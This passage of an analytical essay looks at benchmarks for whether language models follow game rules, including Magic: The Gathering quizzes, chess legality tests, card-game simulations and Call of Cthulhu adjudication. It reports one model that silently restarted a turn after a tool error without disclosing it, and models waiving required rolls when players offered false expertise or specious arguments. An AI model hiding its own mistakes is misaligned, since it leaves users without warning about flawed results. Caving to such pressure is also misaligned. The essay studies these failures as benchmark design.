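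One objection is that people would also find altered rules harder. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under time pressure but expect them to adapt if given enough time, though they didn't test this. Someone testing a model on Magic could give judges the same altered questions, with the rules text open and no time limit. If the judges' accuracy fell from 95% to 90% and the model's fell from 95% to 60%, the extra difficulty would probably explain only a small part of the model's drop in accuracy.

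A change that makes the question easier is even better. The rule-removal test described earlier does this by removing rule 613.8. If Urborg arrived first and a model still gives the official answer, it can hardly have failed because the new rules were too complicated.

### Unfamiliar chess positions

Testers can also keep the rules the same and make the situation unfamiliar. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in three groups of 500 positions. The table shows how often two of the models, at their lowest reasoning settings, answered with an illegal move.

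| Positions | How the researchers chose them | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | At least 1,000 appearances in a database of master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Nearby | Ten random legal moves by each side, giving a position not in the database | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Random | Kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rules for legal moves are the same in all three groups, so Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns.

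That evidence is good but slightly weaker than it looks. In a random position, the player to move may already be in check, which makes most moves illegal. This rarely happens in a well-known opening, so checking a move against the same rules takes more work in a random position. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the groups differ in more than familiarity, and they did not test human players on the positions. Claude's "illegal" moves also include answers in invalid notation, which made up 14.4% of all its answers and nearly half of those counted as illegal. However, the researchers found the same overall pattern when they read the moves from a second notation.

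GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves when it reasoned more. At its minimal reasoning setting, it gave illegal moves in at least 70% of the random positions. At a moderate setting, the rate can't have been above 30%, because the researchers scored each illegal move as a loss of 1,000 points and the average loss was 299.

Pleiss and colleagues are more pessimistic, suggesting that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it remembers. GPT-5's average loss was about 16 times as high in random positions as in familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times as high with moderate reasoning. But the ratio rose because the loss in familiar positions fell to only 12 points. In points, the loss in random positions fell by far the most. A Magic test at the lowest reasoning setting would probably measure recall more than the model's ability to work from the rules.

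Habits can also persist in legal moves, where a test that checks only for illegal moves would miss them. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) gave a chess model shuffled starting positions in which familiar openings are much less useful. The model began by advancing its c-pawn or d-pawn two squares 695 times, compared with 267 times for the chess engine Stockfish.

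A tester needs ordinary questions as well as strange ones, as another chess test shows. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested whether models could detect illegal chess positions. The models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of the 500 positions, but all of them were illegal, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

### Hidden cards

TCG-Bench, a benchmark by Alrashed and colleagues, is a small trading card game. Each player starts with 10 life points and plays Champions, which stay and attack; Spells, which have one immediate effect; and Tricks, which respond to an event. The team published the engine and a set of practice cards but kept the 30 test cards private, so no forum can have discussed them.

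To show that exposure matters, the researchers trained SmolLM3-3B, a small model, on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary training examples. Its win rate against the same computer opponent rose from 16% to 30%. They call this contamination, but "practice" might be a better word because the examples did not include the exact games in the test.

Some of SmolLM3's gain may have come from learning the answer format rather than from playing better. A model has to put its move between two markers, and the program replaces an unreadable answer with a random legal move. When the team used a less strict program to read the answers, the win rate of another model, Qwen3-235B, against a weaker opponent rose from about 20% to 33% without any training. A control model trained on correctly formatted moves from an unrelated game would show how much the format contributed.

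TCG-Bench also measures winning, not rule comprehension. Each prompt includes the rules, the card text and a list of available moves, so the model never has to work out which moves are legal. Alrashed and colleagues report that the models they tested played worse than a random player. The models may have misunderstood the cards, or understood them and chosen badly.

The secrecy would be useful for Magic even though the win rates wouldn't. A judge could write 30 unpublished cards in normal Magic wording and ask a model how they interact with each other and with real cards. Magic has so many cards that an invented one may resemble a real one, so someone should search the card database first.

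Testing a commercial model can expose hidden cards, because the tester has to send the card text to the company that runs the model. If the cards leak, Alrashed and colleagues plan to replace them and keep the engine, which they say preserves comparisons over time. Their own results cast doubt on this, since Qwen3-235B won about 33% of games with the private cards and 19% with the public ones against the same opponent. A replacement set could change scores just as much, so the tester would have to run the earlier models again.

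Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because only a few people will see a private answer. The independent check by a second judge therefore matters even more.

### Questions newer than the model

New card sets lead to new quiz questions several times a year, and a model whose training data ends before a quiz appears can't have memorised its answers. Most of the recent quizzes on the Magic Judges site come from Simon Matthee, a retired judge who writes a blog about the rules. The quizzes for the *Spider-Man*, *Lorwyn Eclipsed*, *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* and *Secrets of Strixhaven* sets, published between October 2025 and April 2026, together contain 91 questions.

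The relevant date is when the training data ends, not when the company releases the model, and companies sometimes add newer material in later stages of training. The tester also has to turn off web search, because the answers appear under the questions in each quiz. Saving a copy of each quiz is sensible too, since Matthee updated the *Strixhaven* quiz the day after publishing it.

A single quiz is too short to measure a model precisely. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 22 questions will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. Combining quizzes helps, but only one or two may be newer than the training data of a model released last month. Questions also stop being new once they enter training data. Alrashed and colleagues point out that the delay before new text enters training data is shrinking, and that constantly replacing questions makes it hard to compare models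 over time.

A more basic objection is that new cards mostly reuse old mechanics. *A Rules Quiz for Lorwyn Eclipsed* (2026) tells readers they needn't study the rules changes for that set because a simplified overview is enough. Even when a set has a new mechanic, an old rule often decides the question.

In one question from Magic Judges' March 2026 quiz, a player can cast the creature Raphael for less mana by also returning an attacking creature to hand. The player wants to return Vizier of the Menagerie, whose ability lets the player spend mana of any type on creature spells. The player can use this ability and still return Vizier, because rule 601.2h lets a player pay the parts of a cost in any order. The player spends the mana while Vizier is still on the battlefield and then returns it. Five months earlier, Magic Judges' *Spider-Man* quiz had explained the same trick with different cards,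 so a model that had read that quiz would have a pattern to follow.

The question still has some value, since applying an old rule to a new card is a large part of what judges do, but it is weaker evidence that the model read the supplied rules. A tester can label each question by what determines its answer.

| What decides the answer | Example | What memory of older rules gives |
|---|---|---|
| An old rule | Returning Vizier after paying the mana | The right answer |
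| A new rule | Who may cast the spell of a "prepared" creature that has changed hands | A guess |
| A new exception to an old rule | Whom Michelangelo attacks | The wrong answer |

The Michelangelo question is set in a game between teams of two. Anna attacks Nina, one of the two opponents, and then replaces the attacking creature with Michelangelo. Normally, when a creature enters the battlefield already attacking, its controller chooses whom it attacks. The new rule 702.190b removes that choice, so Michelangelo has to attack Nina. One of the wrong answers in the quiz lets Anna choose either opponent, and someone who knew only the older rule would pick it.

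Wizards of the Coast scheduled its *Reality Fracture* set for release on October 2, 2026. According to Popverse, the set has alternate-universe versions of classic cards such as Craterhoof Behemoth. Where the old and new versions work differently, a tester could supply the new text and see whether the model follows it or answers from memory of the old card.

### Generated variants and licences

A program can produce more questions than a judge could write. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes games that a program creates at five difficulty levels, including a game in which the player has to find a hidden number. RulesGuru's templates do something similar with cards.

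New details don't always require new reasoning, however. If a program replaces one nonbasic land with another in a question about Blood Moon, the answer is nearly always the same. The items in *MTG-Eval* that reword official rulings have this problem too. Replacing an Island with a nonbasic land is more informative, because Blood Moon turns that land into a Mountain and the answer changes from blue mana to red. A good set of variants mixes changes that alter the answer with changes that don't. If a language model writes the variants, someone should check that they aren't all alike, a risk that Alrashed and colleagues mention.

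Licence terms offer less protection. A careful company might respect RulesGuru's ban on using its code for AI training, but a tester can't check whether it did, and the ban doesn't keep copies of the questions elsewhere out of training data. Licences also restrict testers. Matthee publishes the quizzes as unofficial fan content and notes that parts of the material belong to Wizards, so a tester should get permission before republishing them in a benchmark.

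### A test with old and new cards

A tester can combine these ideas by asking, for example, 100 questions about cards that players have discussed for years and 100 about cards released after the model's training data ends. The model answers each question in two separate conversations, one with the current Comprehensive Rules and one without.

Both conversations include the Oracle text, but without the explanations in brackets that many cards have. On new cards, these often explain a new mechanic, which would reveal part of the missing rule.

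Each old question should be paired with a new one of similar difficulty. For example, one old question could be the earlier puzzle about removing counters from an enchantment with levels, using an older card. A single rule decides it, and the natural guess is wrong.

Its partner question could come from *A Rules Quiz for Secrets of Strixhaven* (2026). Anna takes control of Nelson's creature, Joined Researchers, until the end of the turn. While Anna has it, the creature becomes "prepared", which creates a copy of the spell Secret Rendezvous outside the battlefield. The creature then goes back to Nelson. Under the new rule 722.3c, only the player who currently controls the prepared creature may cast the copy, so Nelson can cast it and Anna can't, though it would be natural to guess that she still could because she created it.

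The table gives some invented results, as percentages of correct answers.

| Old cards, no rules | Old cards, with rules | New cards, no rules | New cards, with rules | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 88 | 40 | 82 | The model remembers the old material and can use new rules |
| 85 | 88 | 40 | 45 | It remembers the old material but can't use new rules |
| 40 | 82 | 40 | 80 | It remembers little and works from the supplied rules |
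| 85 | 88 | 80 | 83 | The new questions leaked, reuse old mechanics or are easy to guess |
| 85 | 70 | 40 | 45 | The long rulebook distracts it |
| 40 | 42 | 40 | 41 | It can't find or apply the relevant rules |

The most useful figure is the gain on new cards when the model is given the rules. In the first row it is 42 points, far too large to be chance with 100 questions. The 3-point gain on old cards could easily be chance. It doesn't show that the model ignored the rulebook, because a model that already knew the answers had little room to improve.

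The result in the second row could also appear if the new questions were harder. Judges who haven't studied either group should therefore answer all the questions with the rules open. If they find one question in a pair much harder than the other, the tester should drop the pair.

For the fourth row, changing a rule can help separate the explanations. The tester could rewrite 722.3c so that only the player who created the copy may cast it, and tell the model to use this version. The correct answer would then be Anna. A model that switches to Anna has probably read the rule, even if it could have guessed the original answer.

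The new questions will still be useful once they appear in a model's training data. Suppose the tester gives the *Strixhaven* quiz to the company's next model, whose training data includes it. If the score without the rules rises from 40% to 80%, but the score with them stays near 82%, the new model has probably learned the set's rules or the quiz answers in training and hasn't become any better at reading a rulebook.

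## Legal play with and without a program that enforces the rules

Even when the cards are new, a model can tell from a written question what kind of rule is at stake. "Does the Island make black mana?" is clearly about mana, for example, and the question describes the battlefield completely. In a game, the model has to notice without prompting that Blood Moon matters while it is thinking about something else, and to remember from turn to turn which cards are where and which lands are tapped. Play can therefore reveal failures of rule adherence that a quiz would miss, but only if an engine isn't already enforcing the rules.

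### Playing inside XMage

In mage-bench, models play Magic against each other on XMage. At each decision, XMage sends the model the game state and the available actions. The model picks one, and XMage works out the result. *I taught LLMs to play Magic*, by the project's developer, GregorStocks, quotes the prompt, which tells models that they can legally play every card on the list with the mana they have. Models can look up a card's Oracle text, but they don't get the Comprehensive Rules, because GregorStocks expects them to have learned the rules in training.

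Suppose a model has an Island, Urborg and Blood Moon on the battlefield and a one-mana black spell in hand. XMage leaves the spell off its list of legal plays, so a model that wrongly treats the Island as a source of black mana plays something else. The mistake matters only if the model had been planning around that spell, and then it looks like poor strategy. XMage also carries out the automatic effects that a player might forget.

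This does seem to happen. A commenter who read the models' reasoning in early games found that they often misremembered what cards cost or did, although they still took legal actions and won. GregorStocks replied that recent changes should have made such errors less common. In mage-bench's *GPT5n Critic (Rakdos Monument Woe) vs Qwen3 Sport (Mono Red Aggro Woe)* (2026), the log of a February game, one model wrote in a single sentence that Mountains provide colourless mana and that they produce red. Such a mistake affects the model's rating only if it leads to a worse choice.

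The ratings use the Elo system, which was designed for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives the expected result of a game between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After each game, the player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). According to mage-bench's *Scoring*, K is 32 and everyone starts at 1600, so after a first game between two new players, the winner has 1616 and the loser 1584. Four two-player formats have separate ratings, and a combined rating pools them. Commander games, which have four players, don't count.

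After 214 games in the second season, with 36 models tested, these were the leaders according to GregorStocks, in *LLM Benchmark Results*.

| Model | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1747 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1737 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1728 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1722 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1696 |

These differences are small. The formula gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 51% expected score against GPT-5.2 and 57% against DeepSeek V3.2. If Claude lost its next game to GPT-5.2, the two would swap places. The models averaged about a dozen games each, and every shuffle adds a lot of luck, so the order of the top five means very little.

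The site also has a model, Claude Opus, review every decision where the player had a real choice. Each blunder gets a weight of 1, 2 or 4, from minor to major, and the total is divided by the number of turns to give an index. One major blunder in ten turns gives 0.4. (The site equates 0.4 with one minor blunder per turn, but that would give 1.) The index measures strategy, and mage-bench calls it "pretty unreliable".

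The site doesn't present either figure as a measure of rule comprehension, and a poor figure could result from a misunderstood rule or from bad judgement.

### Simulating turns without an engine

MTG Auto Deck's *MTG Bench* (2026) tests models without a rules engine. A model simulates turns of Magic using a tool that handles only the deck, with operations such as drawing the top card, putting a card on the bottom and shuffling. The model has to keep track of everything else, including life totals, mana and the battlefield, and make sure its own plays are legal. Even a card instruction such as "scry", which means looking at the top of the deck and deciding what to leave there, takes several uses of the tool.

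The benchmark's developer reasons that a model smart enough to play Magic well doesn't need a rules engine to keep its moves legal. In the developer's view, an engine would improve the worst performances but not the overall quality of the simulation.

GPT-5.5, at its medium reasoning setting, checked the turns for legality and scored them. These are some of the results from June 2026.

| Model | Low setting | Medium setting |
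|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5 | 95.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 88.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | – | 68.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | – | 60.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.6 | 39.8 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, at its high setting, came last with 12.8. The spread is much wider than a gap of a few Elo points, and more reasoning helped every model that ran at two settings. But GPT-5.4 nano beat the larger GPT-5.4 mini, and both easily beat Claude Opus 4.8, which would be strange if the test measured only understanding of Magic. The score probably also depends on whether a model handles the deck tool correctly.

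The published failures support this. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly returned a card to the deck and then reported its own mistake. GPT-5.5 forgot to finish an effect called "discover", in which a player sets aside cards from the top of the deck until a suitable one appears and then puts the rest on the bottom. It left the remaining cards out of the deck and also reported its error. XMage would have returned those cards automatically, so a model could forget this step throughout a mage-bench game without any consequence.

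Claude Fable 5 made a mistake with the tool and then tried to restart the turn without saying so. The grader caught this later. This failure is worse than the other two because someone relying on the simulation would have had no warning.

### When the grading model is also a player

GPT-5.5 ranked first in a table that it graded itself, so its score could be too high for at least two reasons. First, it may make the same rules mistake as a player and as a grader. If it treats an Island as a source of black mana in the Blood Moon position, it will make the illegal play and then approve it, while Claude Fable 5 could lose marks for applying the rule correctly. Second, a grader may find an explanation more convincing when it resembles the grader's own writing.

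A modest bias would be enough to change the order at the top. Suppose GPT-5.5 and Fable each play 100 turns, 85 of them legal, and the score is the percentage that the grader passes. If the grader passes all the legal turns, plus 9 of GPT-5.5's 15 illegal turns but only 3 of Fable's, the scores are 94 and 88, a wider gap than the 5.1 points in the actual results. A bias of this size couldn't explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. The grader doesn't simply favour OpenAI's models either, as GPT-5.4 mini finished far behind Gemini 3.5 Flash, and at the low setting Fable was half a point ahead of GPT-5.5.

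The cheapest check is to have a model from another company grade the same turns. That model should not see the names, and a program should put all the turns in one plain format to remove differences in style. Some invented results show what to look for.

| Marked by | GPT-5.5's turns passed | Fable's turns passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 90% |
| Fable | 91% | 94% |
| Human judges | 90% | 90% |

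Here each model grades itself more leniently. The first two rows are enough to show this pattern, but not the true scores. Two graders can also make the same misreading, so judges need to mark a sample that includes turns both graders passed.

A strong player's few errors may be subtle ones that any grader would tend to miss, which would look like favouritism. To rule this out, a judge can plant the same error, such as tapping an Island for black mana under Blood Moon, in legal turns by both models and see whether the grader catches it equally often.

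### Judging a turn and playing one

MTG Auto Deck reports that models were much better at judging whether a simulated turn was legal than at performing a legal turn. This is plausible because the player has to get every action right, while the grader can reject the whole turn after finding one error. A player that gets each action right 98% of the time completes only about 82% of ten-action turns without a mistake.

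The same arithmetic makes the two abilities hard to compare. If 82% of turns are legal, a grader that always answered "legal" would be right 82% of the time and would appear to judge legality as well as the player follows the rules. A fair comparison would use the same positions for both tasks, give the grader equal numbers of legal and illegal turns, and report its accuracy on each separately.

Independent evidence is mixed. In the GregorStocks discussion, another developer describes a similar experiment in which models played terribly without strict enforcement. Adding a third model as judge helped, but the judge was also "wrong a lot of the time".

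The wide spread of results in *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that models differ greatly in how well they detect illegal chess positions. The positions were probably easier to reject than a subtly illegal Magic turn, since 369 of the 500 broke the rules in more than one way. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the violation but evaluated the position anyway, though the prompt had told it not to.

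So the developer's observation may well be right for MTG Bench, but it isn't a good reason to trust a model as referee without checking it.

### Illegal moves in chess and Ludo

Chess gives a more reliable measure of legal play, because a small program can check every move. *ChessBench* (2026) scores models on coherence, which is the share of moves that were legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal moves. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence in July 2026, at 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games included an illegal move. Three models rank in the top five for both coherence and Elo, and their order by coherence is the reverse of their order by Elo.

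| Model | Coherence | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 1029 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 1119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 1149 |

Gemini evidently played well enough in the games where it broke no rules to make up for the games where it did. Anyone who chose among these three models by rating would have picked the one that broke the rules most.

*ChessBench* also shows that giving a model an engine's list of legal moves can hide how badly it works them out on its own. Claude Opus made a legal move 8% of the time without the list and 73% with it. *ChessBench* concludes that models lack an adequate internal picture of the board. That may be true, but the figures don't establish it, because a model could know where every piece stands and still work out the legal moves badly. Oddly, 27% of Claude Opus's moves were illegal even when it could have picked one from the list.

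Formatting may be part of the explanation. According to the leaderboard notes in *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, the number of mistakes per 1,000 moves includes both illegal moves and replies that don't follow the required format. *LLM Chess* (2025) also treats choosing a move and stating it properly as separate difficulties. A benchmark that reported only the combined total could make its models look worse at chess rules than they were.

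More reasoning reduces illegal moves but doesn't eliminate them. Pleiss and colleagues found that GPT-5 at a moderate reasoning setting still gave illegal moves in more than 10% of unfamiliar positions, even though it used about five times as many reasoning tokens on them as on familiar ones. They contrast this with human error rates below 1%.

An average can also hide one badly misunderstood rule. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which is unrelated to the LudoBench of Peper and colleagues, tested models on Ludo, a race game played with a die. The rate of illegal moves ranged from under 1% for DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku to about 40% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen-Plus had a rate of 4% overall, but 43% when the roll would have carried a piece past the finishing square. Qwen-2.5-7B, the worst model overall, made no illegal moves in the three kinds of position where it had rolled a six and only had to choose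 between bringing out a new piece and moving an old one. A Magic test should likewise report results for blocking, paying costs and choosing targets separately.

How a site handles illegal moves also affects what its results show. On chessbenchllm, a site that runs chess games between models, a player that makes an illegal move is told so and gets one more try. A second illegal move forfeits the game. The site's records for December 2, 2025 list three wins by Claude 3.7 Sonnet over GPT-5 mini, each by forfeit after two moves. These are real failures by GPT-5 mini, but they show almost nothing about how well Claude plays.

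### Dungeons & Dragons with a game engine

*Setting the DC* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of Dungeons & Dragons, falls somewhere between mage-bench and MTG Bench. Models played the heroes, the monsters and the Dungeon Master who runs the game, but only in combat.

UC San Diego's *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls* tested three models that are now long out of date, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, in 27 scenarios. A program kept the true state of the game and offered functions for moving, attacking, rolling dice and checking whether a wall blocked a shot. The models had to decide which functions to use and in what order. The paper describes the program as a guardrail against made-up results.

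According to ScienceBlog's *What Happens When ChatGPT Rolls the Dungeons & Dragons Dice*, models sometimes checked whether an attack was valid, learned that it wasn't, and attempted it anyway. Others looked up an enemy's health, found that the enemy was already dead, and didn't switch to a living one. These are unusually clear failures to follow the rules, because the model had just received the correct answer. In mage-bench, the invalid attack would probably never have appeared on the list of legal moves.

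Claude 3.5 Haiku got the state of the game wrong in 1% of its actions, compared with 4.3% for DeepSeek-V3. Petrova (2026) reports in *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points* that mistakes about characters' health and positions became more common as the conversation grew longer. Errors also accumulated in the GDL and grid tests, but in the Dungeons & Dragons tests the models could have looked up the correct state at any time.

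Automated graders scored the games on six measures, and their scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.96 to 0.98. This is good evidence for the ranking of the models but weaker evidence for the scores themselves, because a grader that always gave ten points too many would still correlate perfectly with an accurate one.

### What a play-based test should record

A single score for play mixes rule-breaking with bad memory and bad strategy. Four separate records would keep them apart.

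| Record | How to count it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal attempts | Illegal first attempts divided by decisions | Effects the model forgot to carry out |
| State errors | Differences between the model's account of the game and the true state | Illegal plans that never changed the state |
| Self-reported mistakes | Share of real errors the model reported before anyone pointed them out | Errors it didn't notice |
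| Results | Wins, draws and losses, with forfeits listed separately | Why the model won or lost |

The tester should count only first attempts when calculating the rate of illegal moves, because a model that is told its move was illegal and tries again can find a legal one by elimination. Unreadable replies should be counted separately, since a model can choose a legal move but write it in the wrong format. The tester should also leave out decisions with only one option.

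Even then, a low rate of illegal moves can mislead, because passing is nearly always legal in Magic. A commenter in the GregorStocks discussion ran a bot for years that did nothing except play lands. It hardly ever had the chance to break a rule, and it occasionally won because opponents left. The tester should publish how often each model passed when it could have acted, and include some positions where passing breaks a rule, such as one where a creature must attack.

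To find state errors, the tester can ask the model at the end of each turn to list life totals, the cards in each zone and any lasting effects. A program can then compare the list with the engine's. The tester should count the first wrong entry separately from the errors that follow from it. For example, a model that forgets that Blood Moon has left the battlefield may list six lands incorrectly because of that one mistake.

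A test of self-reporting should measure both the share of its errors that a model reports and the share of its reports that are correct. If a model makes 20 errors and reports 15 errors, of which 12 are real, it has reported 60% of its errors, and 80% of its reports are correct. Without the second figure, a model could score well by reporting an error after every turn. A silent restart like Fable's should count as an unreported error even if the second attempt has no mistakes.

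Model scores are easier to interpret alongside human scores. Epoch AI's test on *Earthborne Rangers*, a cooperative card game, has 21 possible objectives, and its results show the top and average human scores beside the models'. The results also include 90% confidence intervals, which would make the mage-bench table easier to read.

XMage could supply most of these records if the tester hid its list of legal actions. The model would keep its own account of the game and could propose any action, and the engine would accept or refuse it, so no grading model would be needed. The model could then play from the same positions with the list visible. If it won 50% of its games with the list and 20% without it, the difference would show how much the model relied on the engine. Judges would still have to review a sample of the refusals, since bugs in XMage will cause some.

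## What a score says about following other rules

Most organisations don't need a model that can referee Magic, but they might still care about its score if models that do well on the rulebook also do well with refund policies, tax codes or an employer's instructions. The fifth premise is that they do. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability its designers say it does.

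*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity. It distinguishes several kinds of validity, which would apply to a Magic test roughly as follows.

| Kind of validity | What it would mean for a Magic test |
|---|---|
| Face | The questions look like questions about understanding rules |
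| Content | They cover all the important parts of that ability |
| Predictive | Scores forecast how well models follow rules in real use |
| Convergent | Models that score well also score well on other tests of rules |
| Discriminant | Scores are less closely related to tests of other abilities |

Judge quizzes have face validity, but a test that appears to measure one skill can still reward another. Epoch AI had this problem with its *Earthborne Rangers* test. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped because it exploited a card that bypasses much of the game's fatigue management and travel, which Epoch wanted to measure. The strategy was legal, and the best human player in Epoch's trial used it too, but Epoch banned the card in September 2026 because a high score had come to depend partly on finding "one weird trick". A Magic test in which half the questions were about dependency would have a similar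 weakness.

### Game rules beside laws and policies

Dense rulebooks have a good deal in common with other written rules.

| Feature | In Magic | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Exploration allows a second land each turn | A manager may approve an expense above the limit |
| Priority | An effect that forbids something beats one that allows it | A statute overrides a company's policy |
| Definitions | "Basic" is a label, separate from a land's type | A "resident" for tax purposes may live abroad |
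| Cross-references | The Blood Moon answer needs rules from two chapters | A benefits rule uses a definition of income from another law |

Cross-references seem to cause the same trouble in law as in Magic. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) note in *DAR* that models may fail to find the rule they need for one step of an argument when the rules are long and refer to each other. Letting models look up statutes while reasoning improved the best results, but weaker models often did worse on numerical tasks while using far more tokens.

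Laws and policies also call for kinds of judgment that Magic mostly doesn't. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether a rule banning vehicles from a park covers bicycles. The word "vehicle" doesn't settle the question, whereas Magic defines nearly all its important terms. Most people would also let an ambulance into the park, because keeping it out would defeat the rule's purpose. Magic judges consider purpose mainly when the text is faulty, as it was with Caves and Mounts.

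A mistake about a game card also does less harm than a mistake about a rule that decides whether someone keeps their home. And a quiz gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly, but at work it may face pressure to break a rule. For example, a customer may plead for a refund that the policy forbids, or a rule may prevent the model from finishing its task.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that open-ended judgement is harder than applying explicit rules. It tested ten models, mostly from 2025, on new or obscure material, such as the laws of a fictional country or the rules of an unfamiliar game. An answer counted only if it met every item on a checklist averaging 16.6 items, and the models solved 17.2% of the tasks. When the task was to find and apply explicit legal provisions, every model solved more than 29%. They did considerably worse at legal advice,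 which involves weighing evidence and reasoning from principles. For Qwen 3 Max, the gap was more than 25 percentage points. The two sets of tasks had different checklists, so differences in marking may explain some of the gap. Still, answering a Magic question is much more like applying legal provisions than giving legal advice.

### Waiving a dice roll in Call of Cthulhu

A model can also understand a rule but fail to enforce it when someone argues against it. In the horror role-playing game Call of Cthulhu, the Keeper runs the game and decides whether a player's action succeeds automatically or needs a dice roll. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave this decision to 22 models in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*.

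Each model received a description of the scene, which the prompt defined as objective reality, and the player's account of the action. The prompt told it to call for a roll if and only if the scene implied meaningful risk or difficulty. The player's account came in four versions. In one scene, rain has made a tiled roof slick, and a wide gap separates it from a balcony:

- In the plain version, the player tries to jump across.
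- In the second, the player claims expertise, as an imperial scout who is used to rooftop chases.
- In the third, the player offers a specious argument: the rain creates surface tension, so planting the feet at 45 degrees will double the length of the jump.
- In the fourth, the player plays down the risk by announcing a successful leap.

The roof is equally slippery in all four, so the correct decision is always to call for a roll.

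GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the scenes. Each wrote 384 risky scenes, six for each of 16 skills in each of four settings (such as a 1920s city and ancient China), and 64 routine scenes that needed no roll. Each scene had four versions, which made 1,792 samples per writer and 5,376 in total.

Chen and colleagues set the answers in advance and then had people check them. The game's rulebook calls for a roll when an action is uncertain, failure would matter and the action isn't routine under the circumstances. The researchers prompted the writing models to produce scenes that clearly met this standard or clearly didn't. An experienced Keeper and a long-time player reviewed the samples, a second Keeper reviewed them all independently, and a third checked a random 10%. The researchers kept only risky scenes where several Keepers agreed that a roll was necessary.

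They left out social skills such as persuasion and intimidation, because Keepers decide these differently depending on a character's personality and the pace of the story. This gave them a fairly firm answer key for a game that leaves a lot to the Keeper's discretion, but the results don't cover the actions Keepers would disagree about most.

On average, the models waived 9.26% of the required rolls. They almost never demanded an unnecessary roll (0.08%), but the routine scenes were very easy because they contained no obstacle. The table shows how often some of the models waived a required roll.

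| Model | Plain | Played-down risk | Claimed expertise | Specious argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.33% | 14.32% | 19.01% | 43.14% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.09% | 1.39% | 16.67% | 21.70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.69% | 6.08% | 5.21% | 19.53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.87% | 3.30% | 0.87% | 9.42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.69% | 2.00% | 5.64% | 3.04% |
| Average of all 22 | 3.63% | 6.78% | 9.58% | 17.05% |

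GPT-5.4 waived 96 of 1,152 required rolls when the player spoke plainly and 497 when the player gave a specious argument. The scenes were otherwise the same, so it must have understood the rule reasonably well to make so few errors on the plain versions. This is good evidence that a model can understand a rule and still fail to follow it.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 made a mistake about physics. It may have judged the argument about surface tension to be sound and then applied the rule correctly to the wrong facts. A tester could check by asking the model in a new conversation whether the argument makes the jump any safer. If it answers no, waiving the roll because of that argument was a failure to follow the rule.

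The results for Qwen3-235B-Instruct matter most for a rules quiz. It made the fewest errors of any model on the plain versions, so a plainly worded test would have ranked it first. Yet it gave in to specious arguments more often than GPT-5.5, which made about 30 times as many errors on the plain versions. Newer models weren't reliably better either. GPT-5.4 waived more rolls than GPT-5, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B waived more than the non-reasoning version.

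The 9.26% average failure rate depends on which model wrote the scenes. Models failed on 17.00% of the samples by Gemini and 2.11% of those by GPT-5.4. Gemini's scenes were harder even in their plain versions, which explains part of the difference. The comparison between wordings is more trustworthy because each scene stayed the same.

Human players can also get around a model's checks. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) had nine experienced players try a simplified version of Dungeons & Dragons in which one model told the story and another checked whether the players' actions were allowed. All nine had an action rejected, but six said the checks were easy or fairly easy to bypass. The models were small or old by late-2026 standards.

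A Magic test could include similar pressure. The tester would ask the Blood Moon question plainly, then again with a player who claims ten years' experience as a judge and gives a confident but wrong explanation of the layers. The increase in wrong answers would help show how well the model follows rules under pressure, which the plain score doesn't test.

### What training on card games does to other abilities

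Results so far are mixed on whether training a model on games improves its other work, as one might expect if skill with game rules carried over. Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, trained three small models on 3.1 million moves from eight games, including poker, gin rummy and Japanese mahjong. The models became much better at most of the games, and at some they approached the level of specialised programs. But they became significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Further training on 60,000 examples from those three fields and 8,000 game examples restored some of the lost ability and left most of the game results about the same.

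The training data may explain the decline. Each example gave a position and a list of legal actions, followed by the move a strong player chose. A model could learn which moves tend to win without working out why they were legal. Training on millions of such short answers could also weaken abilities those answers didn't require. The study is therefore better evidence about imitating moves than about learning to read rules.

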